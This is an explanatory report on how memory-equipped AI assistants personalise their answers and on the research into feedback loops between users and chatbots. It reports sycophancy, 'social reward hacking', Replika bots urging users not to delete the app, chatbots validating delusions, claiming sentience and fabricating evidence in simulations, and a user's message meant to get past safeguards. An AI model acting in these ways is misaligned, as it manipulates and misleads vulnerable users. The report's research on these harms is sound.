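# How people and personalised AI systems shape each other, and why the influence is hard to track

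## How one model comes to treat each user differently

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. AI companions use the same technology to offer conversation and company. Each product uses a large language model, a neural network that has learned from a vast body of text how to continue a piece of writing or a dialogue. Early versions began every conversation with no information about the person. The main assistants now have memory, which means they keep information about a user between conversations and feed it back to the model. A personalised system adapts its answers to what it has stored or inferred about a particular user. Personalisation allows influence to run in both directions and build up over time, because what people tell the system alters the answers they get later, and those answers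 may alter what people think, feel and do.

Two people who ask the same product the same question can get different answers. *Dreaming*, OpenAI's June 2026 announcement of a new memory system, gives an example. A user asks ChatGPT what they would need to buy to use TTL, a form of automatic flash exposure, for "my underwater photography setup". Without memory, the reply is a general checklist of strobes, triggers and cables, and the user must work out which of them fit together. A new user would get something similar. With memory, the reply names the user's Sony camera, its underwater housing and two makes of strobe, recommends one trigger by product code, and warns that probably no single trigger will work with both strobes.

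The model itself can be identical in the two cases. With memory on, the system adds notes about the user to the text the model receives, and the model responds to the notes and the question together. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, gives a notation for this. In slightly simplified form, the system draws its answer *y* from the probability distribution p(*y* | *z*, *x*), where *x* is the input and *z* is the state that past use has built up. The input *x* is identical for the diver and the newcomer, but only the diver's *z* includes notes about a camera, a housing and two strobes.

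The notation uses a distribution because language models choose their words partly at random. A person who asks the same thing twice will often get two different wordings, so a difference between two people's answers doesn't prove that the system treats them differently. A system has user invariance if every user who gives the same input faces the same distribution of answers, which is the case when *z* is the same for everyone.

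Some differences in the answers users get come from their subscription plan rather than their history. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* record that since October 2026, subscribers to the Plus plan and above have used GPT-6 Sol in ordinary chat, while people on the Free and Go plans have used GPT-6 Luna. A new Plus subscriber and a new Free user would therefore get answers from different models.

### The conversation, the store and the weights

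Pacchiardi and colleagues sort adaptive systems by where the adaptation happens. The most familiar place is the current conversation. A language model works on the text in its context window, which holds the latest message and the earlier turns, and all of it can affect the next answer. Someone who mentions at the start of a chat that they are a nurse may get a more technical explanation ten messages later. This adaptation is limited to that user's conversation. Every major chat product has it, and it does not depend on memory. Google tells Gemini users that if they switch personalisation off partway through a chat, Gemini can still use the earlier parts of that chat.

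A single conversation can be very long. Gemini 3's context window holds a million tokens (words or fragments of words), according to *Building Personal Intelligence*, a Google paper on personalisation (Venkatachary, 2026). According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, since November 2025 Claude has summarised earlier messages when a chat nears its limit, so that with some exceptions the chat can continue indefinitely. Someone who returns to the same thread for months may therefore find the system well adapted to them, even if it has no memory feature. But if it adapts only within conversations, it starts each new chat with the same *z* for every user.

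A store that persists between conversations removes this common starting point. The system saves information outside the model and later copies the relevant parts into the context window. Product memory works this way. So does retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches a collection of documents and adds passages from it to the model's input. The stored information can last for years, until the user or the company deletes it. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that a store may serve one user or many. In consumer assistants, it normally belongs to one account, and sometimes to only part of one. Each project in Claude, a folder for related chats, has a separate memory, and ChatGPT offers the same separation as an option. The same assistant can therefore use different information to answer the same person at work and at home. Vonk (2026) found memory in ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok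 and Perplexity in *Which AI assistant?*, a consumer comparison from September.

The last place is the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model turns input into output. As of January 2026, no mainstream assistant was known to adjust its weights during use. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes the standard practice at that time. Developers train a model, freeze it, evaluate it and deploy it, and its weights change only when they release a new version. Pacchiardi and colleagues likewise list automatic weight changes after deployment as a method still under research. Such changes would carry over from one conversation to the next, and a developer could apply them to one shared model or keep a separate set for each user. They would also be harder to reverse than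 a stored note, which a user can delete. The Oxford article points out that nobody has a reliable way to remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights.

Conversations also affect the model's weights, but more slowly, when companies use them to train new versions. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* says that, for personal accounts, the company may use chats and remembered information to improve its models unless the user has turned that setting off. Venkatachary explains that Google does not train Gemini directly on a user's Gmail inbox or photo library, but does train it on prompts and responses, and on the summaries, excerpts and inferences used to produce those responses. Millions of people use the same new version, and one person's chats are a minute share of its training data, so this training changes the model without personalising it.

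Today's products therefore personalise by giving a shared model different text for each person. The effect *z* can have depends on what the companies put into it, and they have steadily put in more since 2024.

### How product memory grew

OpenAI began testing memory with a small share of ChatGPT users in February 2024. Its *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) explained that users could tell ChatGPT to remember something or let it pick up details by itself. If a parent mentioned that their toddler loved jellyfish, ChatGPT might later design a birthday card with a jellyfish in a party hat. OpenAI dates the full launch to April 2024, and free users had the feature by September. Users could read the list of these "saved memories" and delete entries from it. The system added to the list only during a conversation, and mostly on a strong cue such as an instruction to remember a trip. Entries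 also went out of date. OpenAI's *Dreaming* compared the experience to talking with someone who had taken a few notes and forgotten everything else.

In April 2025 ChatGPT began to draw on all of a user's past conversations as well as the saved list. Paying users got this first, and free users got a lighter version in June that covered recent chats. The change relied on the first version of a process that OpenAI calls dreaming, which runs in the background and composes a set of memories from many past conversations. ChatGPT can therefore store a detail that nobody asked it to keep. For a year dreaming supplemented the saved list, but the version that OpenAI released on 4 June 2026 can work without it. This version also updates memories as time passes. After a trip, for example, it changes "You're going to Singapore in July" to a note that the user went to Singapore in July 2026. Paying users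 in the United States got the update first. OpenAI had cut the computing power needed to serve free users to about a fifth, which made it practical to extend dreaming to them over the following weeks.

OpenAI tested its successive memory systems on prompts that call for stored information. Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* reports that between the 2025 and 2026 systems, factual recall rose from 67.9% to 82.8%, adherence to the user's preferences from 55.3% to 71.3%, and accuracy where the passage of time affects the right answer from 52.2% to 75.1%. The new system still failed on about a quarter of the time-sensitive prompts. In 2024, saved memories alone scored 41.5% on recall, according to Inbenta's *OpenAI ChatGPT Dreaming V3 Doubles Memory Recall, Rolls Out to All Users* (2026). These scores measure how reliably the contents of *z* are used in answers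 that need them, but not how often everyday questions need them or whether people are better off as a result.

As ChatGPT's memory grew, users could see less of what it held. It can now draw on past chats, saved memories, files, connected apps such as Gmail, and custom instructions, which are standing directions that the user writes. Users see a summary instead of a complete list, and OpenAI warns on its help page that the summary may leave out details the system can use. A personalised answer may come with a list of sources, but that list may also omit factors that shaped the response. Some users disliked the change. In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, one user described using the old list as "a lightweight configuration layer", a set of deliberate settings, and said the automatic summary had disrupted it. Users can still switch back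 to the old list where that option is available.

Anthropic added memory to Claude on business plans in September 2025, on paid personal plans from October and on the free plan in March 2026. At first the system wrote a single summary of the user's chats and refreshed it every 24 hours. In July 2026 Anthropic replaced the summary with separate entries that Claude reads and updates during the conversation, so a deadline mentioned in one chat is available in the next. In August 2026 it extended the same memory to Cowork, a product in which Claude carries out longer tasks. According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, from the same month, users can read, edit or delete everything Claude remembers, topic by topic. Memory is on by default for personal plans. It excludes health, religion, politics and similar subjects unless the user chooses to include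 them.

Deleting a chat does not delete the Claude memories that came from it, according to Anthropic's help page *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. The page also describes an experimental way to import memories from other AI services or export them from Claude. A person's *z* can therefore remain after the conversations that produced it are deleted, and can move from one company's model to another's.

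Google has been the most explicit about giving up user invariance. In *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features* (August 2025), it said it wanted an assistant that does not simply respond to your prompt as it would to anyone else's. Gemini began to learn from past chats that month, with the setting on by default. 9to5Google (2026) reported that this feature reached free users worldwide, except in Europe, from February 2026. In January 2026, Google added Personal Intelligence, which lets Gemini draw on Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and Search. These connections are off by default. All Gemini users in the United States could turn them on from March, according to MacRumors' *Google's Personal Intelligence Now Rolling Out to Free Gemini Users* (2026). Subscribers elsewhere got the feature in April, but Android Authority noted that the European Economic Area, Switzerland and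 the United Kingdom were excluded, so for a time the content of *z* depended partly on where a person lived.

Venkatachary describes how Personal Intelligence selects from a user's data, since someone's emails and photos can exceed even a million-token context window many times over. When a user asks for restaurants near the hotel on an upcoming trip, Gemini searches their email for the booking, looks for past restaurant reservations and other signs of taste, puts the relevant pieces into the context window and then replies. In a fault Google calls "tunnel vision", the system might answer a request for a trip to Australia with an itinerary of coffee shops because the user likes them, or suggest only running socks because the user has a marathon coming up. It may also attribute someone else's tastes to the user, for example when the heavy metal tickets in their inbox were a present for a brother.

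None of these systems personalises every reply. ChatGPT looks for relevant context when it is likely to improve a response, and Gemini answers general questions without personalising them. For many inputs, two users with very different histories may therefore get almost the same distribution of answers, though how often this happens has to be measured. Users can get a rough idea of how personalisation affects their own answers. Gemini has offered a button that regenerates a personalised answer without personalisation, and ChatGPT's temporary chats ignore memory and custom instructions unless the user chooses otherwise. Even in those chats, OpenAI may make limited use of context for safety in rare, high-risk situations.

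### Personalisation, repeated exposure and change in the user

The length of a system's memory doesn't determine how the system affects a person. Repeated exposure means using an AI system again and again, whether or not it is personalised. A student who practises essays every evening with an assistant whose memory is off has a great deal of exposure and almost no personalisation. The diver who returns after a year and gets the right product code has a great deal of personalisation but almost no repeated exposure.

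Lasting change in the user is a difference in beliefs, habits, skills or feelings that persists after the conversation ends. The student or the diver might show such a change, or neither might. Personalisation and exposure can also affect each other. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that a system's output influences what the user types next, and that this input becomes part of the state that shapes the next answer. This feedback loop is one of their reasons for arguing that testers should follow a system's behaviour over time.

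Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice, shows why the terms need to stay separate. A model may flatter everyone equally, so that a heavy user gets more flattery than a light one simply by using it more. Or it may flatter a particular person more as it gathers information about them. Anthropic considered the second possibility before it brought memory to individual subscribers in October 2025. Its *Bringing memory to Claude* reports tests of whether memory could reinforce harmful patterns in conversations or lead to "over-accommodation".

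Researchers can separate these causes with a randomised trial, which assigns participants to treatments by chance so that the groups differ at the start only by luck. If researchers randomly choose who has memory switched on, and everyone uses the assistant equally, a later difference between the groups suggests that personalisation had an effect. If they randomly choose who uses the assistant at all, the difference reflects the whole experience, including repeated exposure. To find out whether a change lasts, they have to measure participants again after those participants stop using the assistant.

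## The view that each user and AI form a loop that must be studied on its own

Some researchers think a person and an AI system change each other with each exchange, and that the result depends on the whole sequence. In their view, someone could know everything about a model at its release and about a user at sign-up, and still not know how the two would behave together a year later. A randomised trial can usefully separate the effect of memory from the effect of repeated exposure, but they think this misses what matters most. They therefore want to study the pair over time. Their support comes mostly from argument and simulation, and the rest from a small set of real conversation records.

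### Preferences that form inside the relationship

In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) describe how developers usually get an AI system to do what people want. Developers specify or demonstrate human goals for the system to learn, then correct it using people's judgements of whether it meets those goals. This procedure assumes that the goals exist before the system arrives and stay the same while it learns. A long relationship undermines that assumption, because contact with the system can change both what users want and how they judge what they get, so alignment becomes, in the paper's words, "a non-stationary target".

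Suppose a man asks an assistant for reassurance about his work every evening. After six months he wants reassurance more than he did at the start, and he rates the assistant highly for providing it. Researchers can't tell from those ratings whether the assistant serves him well, because it helped create the desire it now satisfies.

Kirk and colleagues use the term "socioaffective alignment" for aligning an AI system with human goals while accounting for how the user and the system influence each other. They study conflicts within one person, and distinguish this from sociotechnical work on AI, which examines institutions, markets and the competing interests of different groups.

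Kirk and colleagues expect these conflicts to intensify as people come to see themselves as having a relationship with an AI. Social psychologists find that in close human relationships, each party's behaviour affects the other, neither party is replaceable, and past exchanges shape later ones. Most chats lacked these features when Kirk and colleagues wrote, but they predicted that personalisation would add them, and product memory now carries the past into later chats. They argue that the relationship's influence comes mainly from the user's perception of it, so the AI doesn't have to feel anything.

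Proponents of this view warn of "social reward hacking". In AI safety, reward hacking means scoring well on the stated objective in a way that defeats its purpose. The standard example is a cleaning robot that knocks over vases so that it has more mess to clean up. In the social version, a system's warmth, flattery or apparent need shapes the user's preferences in ways that improve some short-term measure, such as conversation length or ratings, but harm the user's long-term well-being. This can happen without anyone intending it, since training a model to win approval can make it sycophantic. Chatbots from the companion service Replika have tried to talk users out of deleting the app.

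A system that can change what its user wants also needs some standard other than the user's wants of the moment. Kirk and colleagues don't supply one, but they set out three dilemmas that any standard would have to resolve, each tied to a psychological need:

- **Present and future selves.** A student may want the answer tonight and also want to be able to work it out by the summer. An assistant that always gives the answer satisfies the first wish and may weaken the student's competence. One that holds back risks annoying the student for a benefit that may never come.
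- **Autonomy.** People normally judge an influence by their own values. If the relationship has altered those values, their approval is weaker evidence that the influence was legitimate. The authors concede that telling legitimate preference change from undue influence remains hard in practice.
- **Human bonds.** A companion can ease loneliness. A companion that never disagrees may also leave a person less able to handle compromise and conflict with other people. Loneliness often precedes strong attachment to an AI, so reliance could feed on itself.

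This is a conceptual argument, and the authors measure none of the changes they describe. They point out that much of what is known about people's social responses to computers comes from single-session experiments. They call for studies of real interactions in natural settings, with the user's psychological response as a main object of study.

### How each side adapts to the other

*The User-In-Context Framework* (Fabes, Martin and Costanzo, 2026) gives a more detailed account of how the adaptation happens. It builds on the work of Urie Bronfenbrenner, a psychologist who explained child development by the settings around the child, from the family outwards to the culture. The framework replaces the person at the centre of Bronfenbrenner's model with the relationship between user and chatbot, which it treats as the unit of analysis.

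They describe four ways in which the two sides shape each other. Users state preferences openly, through ratings and settings. They also reveal preferences by what they ask again, what they accept and when they leave. Users also learn which phrasings work and adjust to the chatbot's style, so the chatbot then adapts to a user who has already adapted to it. With heavy use, these habits become routines, such as a greeting that gets a certain kind of reply. The authors argue that both the user and the chatbot change between interaction 10 and interaction 500.

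In one example used to support this view, two people receive the same mild criticism of a plan from a chatbot. A confident user, 800 interactions into using it as a research tool, takes the criticism as a useful check. A lonely person, 80 interactions into using a companion chatbot, takes it as rejection. A study that scored only the chatbot's reply would find no difference between the two cases.

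Fabes and colleagues want researchers to measure how a personalised chatbot adapts to each user, including how often it flatters or challenges them. Researchers usually assign participants to an AI "condition" and assume that everyone in it gets the same treatment. But after a few hundred exchanges with a personalised system, two participants in the same condition may be dealing with chatbots that behave differently. A ten-minute session avoids this problem, but researchers can learn little from it about how a relationship develops.

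The framework organises possible causes but does not estimate the size of their effects. Some of its claims involve stronger adaptation than today's product memory, which mainly stores facts and preferences. An example would be a system that adjusted to the moment when each user loses interest. Several causes in the framework's outer layers, such as model updates and content policies, affect many users at once, so researchers studying each user-AI pair would still need to study what all the pairs share.

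Recommender systems, which choose the posts, products or routes that people see, are an older example of mutual influence. *Human-AI coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which people's choices become training data, the trained system makes recommendations, and those recommendations affect people's next choices, which are used for training again. A study that looks at only one direction of this influence misses how errors can build up between people and the system.

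Predictive policing shows the problem. Pedreschi and colleagues describe a simulation in which a program sends officers each day to the districts where it predicts the most crime. The officers find more crime in those districts because they are there to find it, and their reports go back into the program. The program therefore keeps sending officers to the same places, and in the long run its estimates of crime diverge from the historical record. Someone who saw only the new reports would think they confirmed the predictions. The researchers who built the simulation corrected the loop by making the program less likely to send officers back to a district as reports from it came in.

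Pedreschi and colleagues say that researchers studying such loops in real life need to know at every step what the system recommended, how people reacted and how the company retrained the system on those reactions. Existing datasets typically record people's choices without the recommendations that came before them. The equivalent for an AI assistant would be a record of what it had stored about a user at each point, what it said and what the user did next.

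The comparison with recommenders supports the idea of a loop better than it supports studying each user separately. A recommender typically learns from a whole population, and many of the outcomes that interest Pedreschi and colleagues, such as traffic jams and political polarisation, are collective. They think AI systems that deal with people one to one have had less influence so far than large online platforms, but they expect similar loops as one-to-one systems spread.

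### Why a test at release may not describe what each user meets

Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that safety tests run before release lose some of their meaning once a system adapts to its users. In the notation used earlier, a test at release samples answers from p(*y* | *z*₀, *x*), where *z*₀ is the system's state before anyone has used it. A person who has used the system for a year gets answers from p(*y* | *z*, *x*), where *z* is a state that no tester has seen. The test still applies if the two distributions are close, but a test at release can't show whether they are.

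Pacchiardi and colleagues describe a system by its behavioural profile, meaning what it is able to do and what it tends to do. As *z* changes, the profile may move along a path they call its trajectory. Ordinary use could make the profile worse. In one of their hypothetical cases, a medical assistant learns from many empathetic conversations and becomes worse at reasoning about patients' privacy. Retesting the system after every change would catch this, but a company can't do that for millions of separately adapting accounts. Filters that block harmful outputs would still help with the clearest cases, but Pacchiardi and colleagues think the filters could miss a new tendency or catch it too late.

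Proponents of this view use two ideas from mathematics to explain why even a long series of tests might mislead. Some systems are chaotic, meaning that tiny differences at the start grow exponentially, which is why nobody can forecast the weather far ahead. Others have several attractors, which are states that nearby trajectories move towards and tend to stay in. An AI system's memory could work like this if stored notes affected which notes the system retrieved and wrote next. Testers might run a thousand trajectories that all settle into harmless behaviour, yet never start one close enough to a harmful attractor to find it.

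One pair of diverging trajectories is enough to show that a system is sensitive to small differences, but no finite number of pairs that stay close can rule this out. This asymmetry strengthens the case for testing assistants for such sensitivity, but it doesn't show that today's assistants are chaotic or have harmful attractors. Pacchiardi and colleagues treat both as open empirical questions and propose test environments that would put a system through long sequences of use.

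The trajectory of a person's exchanges with an AI can also matter when every answer would pass inspection. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes a hypothetical person who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the person's distress, offers a plausible interpretation and breaks no rule. Over many sessions, the assistant learns which explanations the person accepts and offers more of them, until other explanations become harder to consider. The paper uses the term "trajectory neglect" for safety work that overlooks such harms because it concentrates on catastrophes, identifiable incidents and single outputs.

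Li and colleagues also cite research on social media as a reason to follow individuals. In one study of adolescents, the link between social media use and momentary well-being was positive for some, negative for others, and small or absent for the rest, so an average would describe few of them well. They are careful about how far they take the comparison. Repetition also helps people learn and get support, so they say an assessment must name a specific harm and show how it relates to AI use before it counts a change in the user as damage.

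### How a belief can grow between a person and a chatbot

The most developed account of a harmful loop comes from psychiatry and neuroscience. In *Technological folie à deux* (2025; final version in *Nature Mental Health*, 2026), Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues argue that a chatbot can take the place of the second person in a folie à deux, a condition in which two people share a delusion and reinforce it in each other. They apply words such as "belief" to the chatbot only as shorthand for its role in the conversation.

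Their account starts with training. Companies commonly ask people to rate a model's answers, then adjust the model to produce more of what the raters liked. People tend to like answers that agree with them, so the model learns to validate users' views. When a user brings the chatbot an existing worry, perhaps that colleagues are plotting against them, it replies in fluent, confident language that treats the worry as reasonable. The user takes this as confirmation from a knowledgeable and impartial source, becomes more convinced, and states the worry more strongly in the next message. The chatbot bases its next reply on the conversation so far, including that stronger message, so its reply goes further too.

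Attachment can grow alongside the belief. A user who comes to see the chatbot as a friend may trust it more and talk to other people less, and so lose contact with the people most likely to disagree. Dohnány and colleagues think milder versions of this process could affect anyone, but they expect the risk to be greatest for people with certain mental health conditions. People with psychosis, for example, tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence, and socially anxious people may prefer a companion that can't reject them.

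A simple calculation, with invented numbers, shows how much can depend on the strength of the influence. Let *u* stand for the strength of a user's belief and *s* for the strength with which the system's replies support it. Both start at 1. In each round, each keeps 0.8 of its own last value and adds *k* times the other's last value:

*u*(next) = 0.8*u* + *ks*

*s*(next) = 0.8*s* + *ku*

When *k* is zero, neither side responds to the other, and both values fade to about 0.11 after ten rounds. The two values start equal and follow the same rule, so they stay equal for any *k*, and each round multiplies them by 0.8 + *k*. If *k* is 0.1, the multiplier is 0.9 and both values are about 0.35 after ten rounds. If *k* is 0.3, the multiplier is 1.1 and they reach about 2.59. The belief fades for any *k* below 0.2 and grows for any *k* above it.

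The user and the system need not be equally responsive. If the user's responsiveness is *a* and the system's is *b*, the long-run multiplier is 0.8 + √(*ab*). With a system at *b* = 0.3, the belief would fade in a user with *a* = 0.1 and grow in a user with *a* = 0.2. Testing the system alone would not reveal this, because the outcome depends on the product of the two numbers. Real beliefs don't grow without limit, and nobody has measured *a* or *b* in this form, so the example shows only that a small difference in responsiveness can determine whether a belief grows or fades.

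Dohnány and colleagues looked for mutual influence in 300 simulated conversations, using OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to play both the chatbot and the user. Each conversation had ten turns and began with the user wondering whether teammates had left them out of lunch on purpose. The researchers gave the simulated users different levels of paranoia and the chatbot one of six personas, ranging from one that reinforced paranoia to one that asked questions. They ran each combination of paranoia level and persona ten times. Another copy of the model rated the paranoia in every message from 1 to 10.

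In the simulation, paranoia in the user's or chatbot's messages predicted paranoia in the other's next message. The coefficient was 0.374 from chatbot to user and 0.450 from user to chatbot, both statistically significant after controlling for the pairing, the point in the conversation and each side's earlier paranoia. The researchers instructed the chatbot to adopt personas meant to imitate habits that might emerge over long use. The simulation therefore shows what could happen once a chatbot behaves that way, but it does not show whether ordinary use makes it do so.

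*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates the user with equations instead of a language model. The equations follow Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability when evidence arrives. The simulated user starts out 50% confident in each of two opposing claims, for example that vaccines are safe or that they are dangerous. In each round, the user states one of the claims, chosen with a probability equal to the user's confidence in it, and the bot reports one piece of evidence. An impartial bot picks a true item at random. A sycophantic bot reports whatever will most increase the user's confidence in the claim just stated, and makes it up if necessary. The user assumes that the bot is impartial.

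Each true report favours the correct claim 60% of the time, so one report moves the user from 50% to 60% confidence in the claim it favours. Twelve more reports for one claim than for the other take her past 99%. If a few early reports favour the false claim by chance, she voices that claim more often, and a sycophantic bot then gives her more evidence for it.

The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99% confident of the false claim. This almost never happened with an impartial bot. It happened significantly more often when one reply in ten was sycophantic, and in half of the conversations when every reply was. At every level of sycophancy, a comparison bot that made things up at random, regardless of the user's opinion, led to this outcome less often. The comparison isolates the effect of the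 loop because both bots give false evidence, but only the sycophantic one responds to the user.

Restricting the sycophantic bot to true statements made spirals rarer but did not end them, because the bot could still choose which truths to report. Telling the user that the bot might be sycophantic also reduced spirals without ending them. In a sample of ten conversations with a bot that was sycophantic 80% of the time, some users soon became sure of the truth and others of the falsehood. The users had identical starting points, and chance early in the conversation led them to different conclusions.

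### The records of real delusional spirals

Allan Brooks became convinced in May 2025 that he had made a major mathematical discovery. Adler (2025) analysed his ChatGPT transcripts, which run to more than a million words, in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*. For nearly a month, ChatGPT encouraged him to believe that he had found critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world depended on him. According to Chandra and colleagues, Brooks came to suspect that the chatbot was flattering him but continued to spiral into delusion. They also describe Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who began by using a chatbot for office tasks. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe, and he cut ties with his family.

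*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) draws on 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Some participants came through the Human Line Project, which supports people in this position, and others through journalists or public announcements. The researchers read samples and drew up 28 codes for what users and chatbots did, then had a language model apply the codes to every message. The model agreed with the majority of human raters in 77.9% of 560 sampled judgements.

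Users expressed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of theirs. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it in the next three messages and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. Conversations went on more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side as after other messages. This may be because romance prolongs conversations, or because people who are already absorbed are more likely to turn to romance.

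Some participants built a kind of memory by hand. One asked the chatbot to write a ritual message that would preserve its personality despite the company's safeguards, then pasted the message into one conversation after another, revising it along the way. The chatbot said the message had produced "emergent behavior". Others developed coded messages to check that they were still talking to "their" chatbot. A determined user can apparently carry a relationship across conversations without a memory feature.

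Moore and colleagues describe what happened in these conversations but do not establish whether the user or the AI drove it. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) examines that question using 390,447 messages from 19 people, recruited through the same support group and through media contacts. The two teams overlap and used the same annotation method, so the studies amount to one body of evidence.

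Their model assumes that each delusional message makes later ones more likely, and that this influence fades. A message can influence the other party's later messages or the sender's own, which gives four paths of influence. The researchers estimated the strength of each path and its half-life, the number of turns the affected party takes before half the influence is gone. They also calculated the average influence that had built up by the time of each message, measured in log-odds. An increase of 0.69 in log-odds doubles the odds that a message is delusional, and an increase of 1.1 roughly triples them.

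| Path of influence | Strength of a push | Half-life (turns) | Average built-up influence (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

Mehta and colleagues found that users had a strong but brief influence on the chatbot, while its influence on them was weaker but lasted longer. The chatbot's influence on its own later messages built up far more than any other, so once it had endorsed a delusion, it tended to keep doing so. Removing the chatbot's influence on the user from their statistical model made it fit the data significantly worse, which counts against the idea that chatbots merely echo what their users already believe.

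The estimates also suggest that chatbots affect some people more strongly than others. The chatbot's push on the user averaged 1.25 across participants, with a standard deviation of 0.62. Someone one standard deviation above the average would be about three times as responsive as someone one below. In the worked example, a difference of that size could easily determine whether a belief fades or grows. The researchers warn, though, that 19 people are too few to estimate such differences firmly.

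The use of a language model to label the messages adds further uncertainty. About a third of the user messages it marked as delusional were not delusional according to human raters. The model was also given the three messages before each one it labelled, so a delusional reply from the chatbot may have made the user's next message look more delusional than it was, which would exaggerate the influence between user and chatbot. Nearly all the participants whose chatbot was known had used GPT-4o, and ChatGPT has since moved to newer models.

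### Simulated users and extreme cases

None of the simulations included a person. In the study by Dohnány and colleagues, one model played the user, played the chatbot and scored the result, so any tendency of that model, such as following the tone of the conversation, could look like mutual influence. Dohnány and colleagues accept that simulated users provide little evidence of how people think. They present the study as evidence about the chatbot's side of the loop and as groundwork for controlled tests with people.

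Chandra and colleagues avoid this problem by using equations to model a user who reasons perfectly, instead of having a language model imitate people. They argue that if even this user can spiral, it should be no surprise when real people do. However, their user has no other source of evidence. She can't ask a friend, read a newspaper or get bored and leave, any of which might stop a spiral. The model establishes that a spiral can happen without poor reasoning, but it doesn't measure how often real people spiral.

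The chat logs come from real people, but from an extreme group. All of them had reported harm, and Moore and colleagues left out logs that showed no evidence of delusions. There was no comparison group of people who used the same chatbots just as much without harm. The logs therefore can't show how common spirals are, or which features of a conversation lead to one. Mehta and colleagues reply that with so many people using chatbots, even a very small share can mean thousands or hundreds of thousands of people. By the time Chandra and colleagues wrote, the Human Line Project had documented almost 300 cases. These figures are a good reason to take the harm seriously, but a much weaker reason to think that similar loops operate in ordinary use.

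Some of these people might have become deluded without a chatbot. Radio and television shaped the content of earlier delusions without necessarily causing them. Mehta and colleagues respond that a chatbot's delusional messages help to predict the user's later ones, even after accounting for the user's own earlier messages. The chatbot's influence would produce this pattern, but so might something outside the conversation, such as lack of sleep, that affected what the user wrote over several messages. An experiment could distinguish these explanations, but Mehta and colleagues rightly say that trying to induce delusions would be unethical. Researchers can still randomise milder features of a chatbot and follow people over time, as they have in a four-week trial of relationship-seeking AI, which displays warmth and an interest in a continuing bond with the user.

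## The view that shared model behaviour and repeated use matter more than personalisation

On this view, an assistant's influence comes mostly from how the model behaves towards everyone and how often a person uses it, and less from what it has stored about them. Two people on the same subscription plan use the same model, even if its memory holds different information about each. If training has made the model agree too readily or sound warm, it will tend to do so with both.

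This view is compatible with feedback loops. In the simulations by Chandra and colleagues, chance helped determine which users became sure of a falsehood, but the share who did depended on how sycophantic the bot was. Researchers can measure that share without closely following any one user and bot. They could randomly assign a large group of people to a more or a less sycophantic model and compare the results. A developer who then made the shared model less sycophantic would protect all its users at once, which is much easier than monitoring millions of separate accounts.

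The evidence for this view comes mainly from experiments on political persuasion and a five-day trial at Google DeepMind. The experiments compare the effect of changing the model with the effect of tailoring it to the person. The trial compares chatbots that had information about their users with one that started afresh each day.

### Tailored persuasion

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They instructed 19 language models to persuade participants on 707 political issues, in conversations averaging nine minutes. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation.

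The researchers personalised the models in three ways. They gave some models the participant's starting opinion and reasons for it. They trained others on conversations accompanied by that information and nine other facts about the person, such as age and party. They also used a separate model, which had all this information, to pick whichever possible reply it predicted would be most persuasive. On average, personalisation added 0.43 percentage points to the change in opinion (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). No method added more than one point in any experiment.

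Changes that would reach every user had larger effects than personalisation. Models told to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.34 points, and models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved it by 10.60. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 3.50 points more than the August 2024 version, a difference about eight times the gain from personalisation. The newer version was more persuasive whether or not it had information about the user, and Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in the later stages of OpenAI's training.

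Even the models without personal information could respond to what people wrote during the conversation. The 0.43 points therefore measure the added effect of knowing something about a person in advance, beyond anything the model picks up in about seven turns.

Other experiments give a less consistent picture. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites Salvi and colleagues (2025) for the claim that personalisation raises the odds of persuasion by 81.2%. But *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) notes that Salvi and colleagues compared GPT-4 with human debaters, so the figure combines the effects of using personal information and of replacing a person with GPT-4. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) summarises work by Argyle and colleagues, who found that personalisation gave only modest gains over a well-written generic message.

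In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised appeals for donations raised more than generic ones in one study but not in the other. Appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both studies. An AI product's memory of a user can also get their tastes wrong, which might make the assistant less persuasive than one with no memory.

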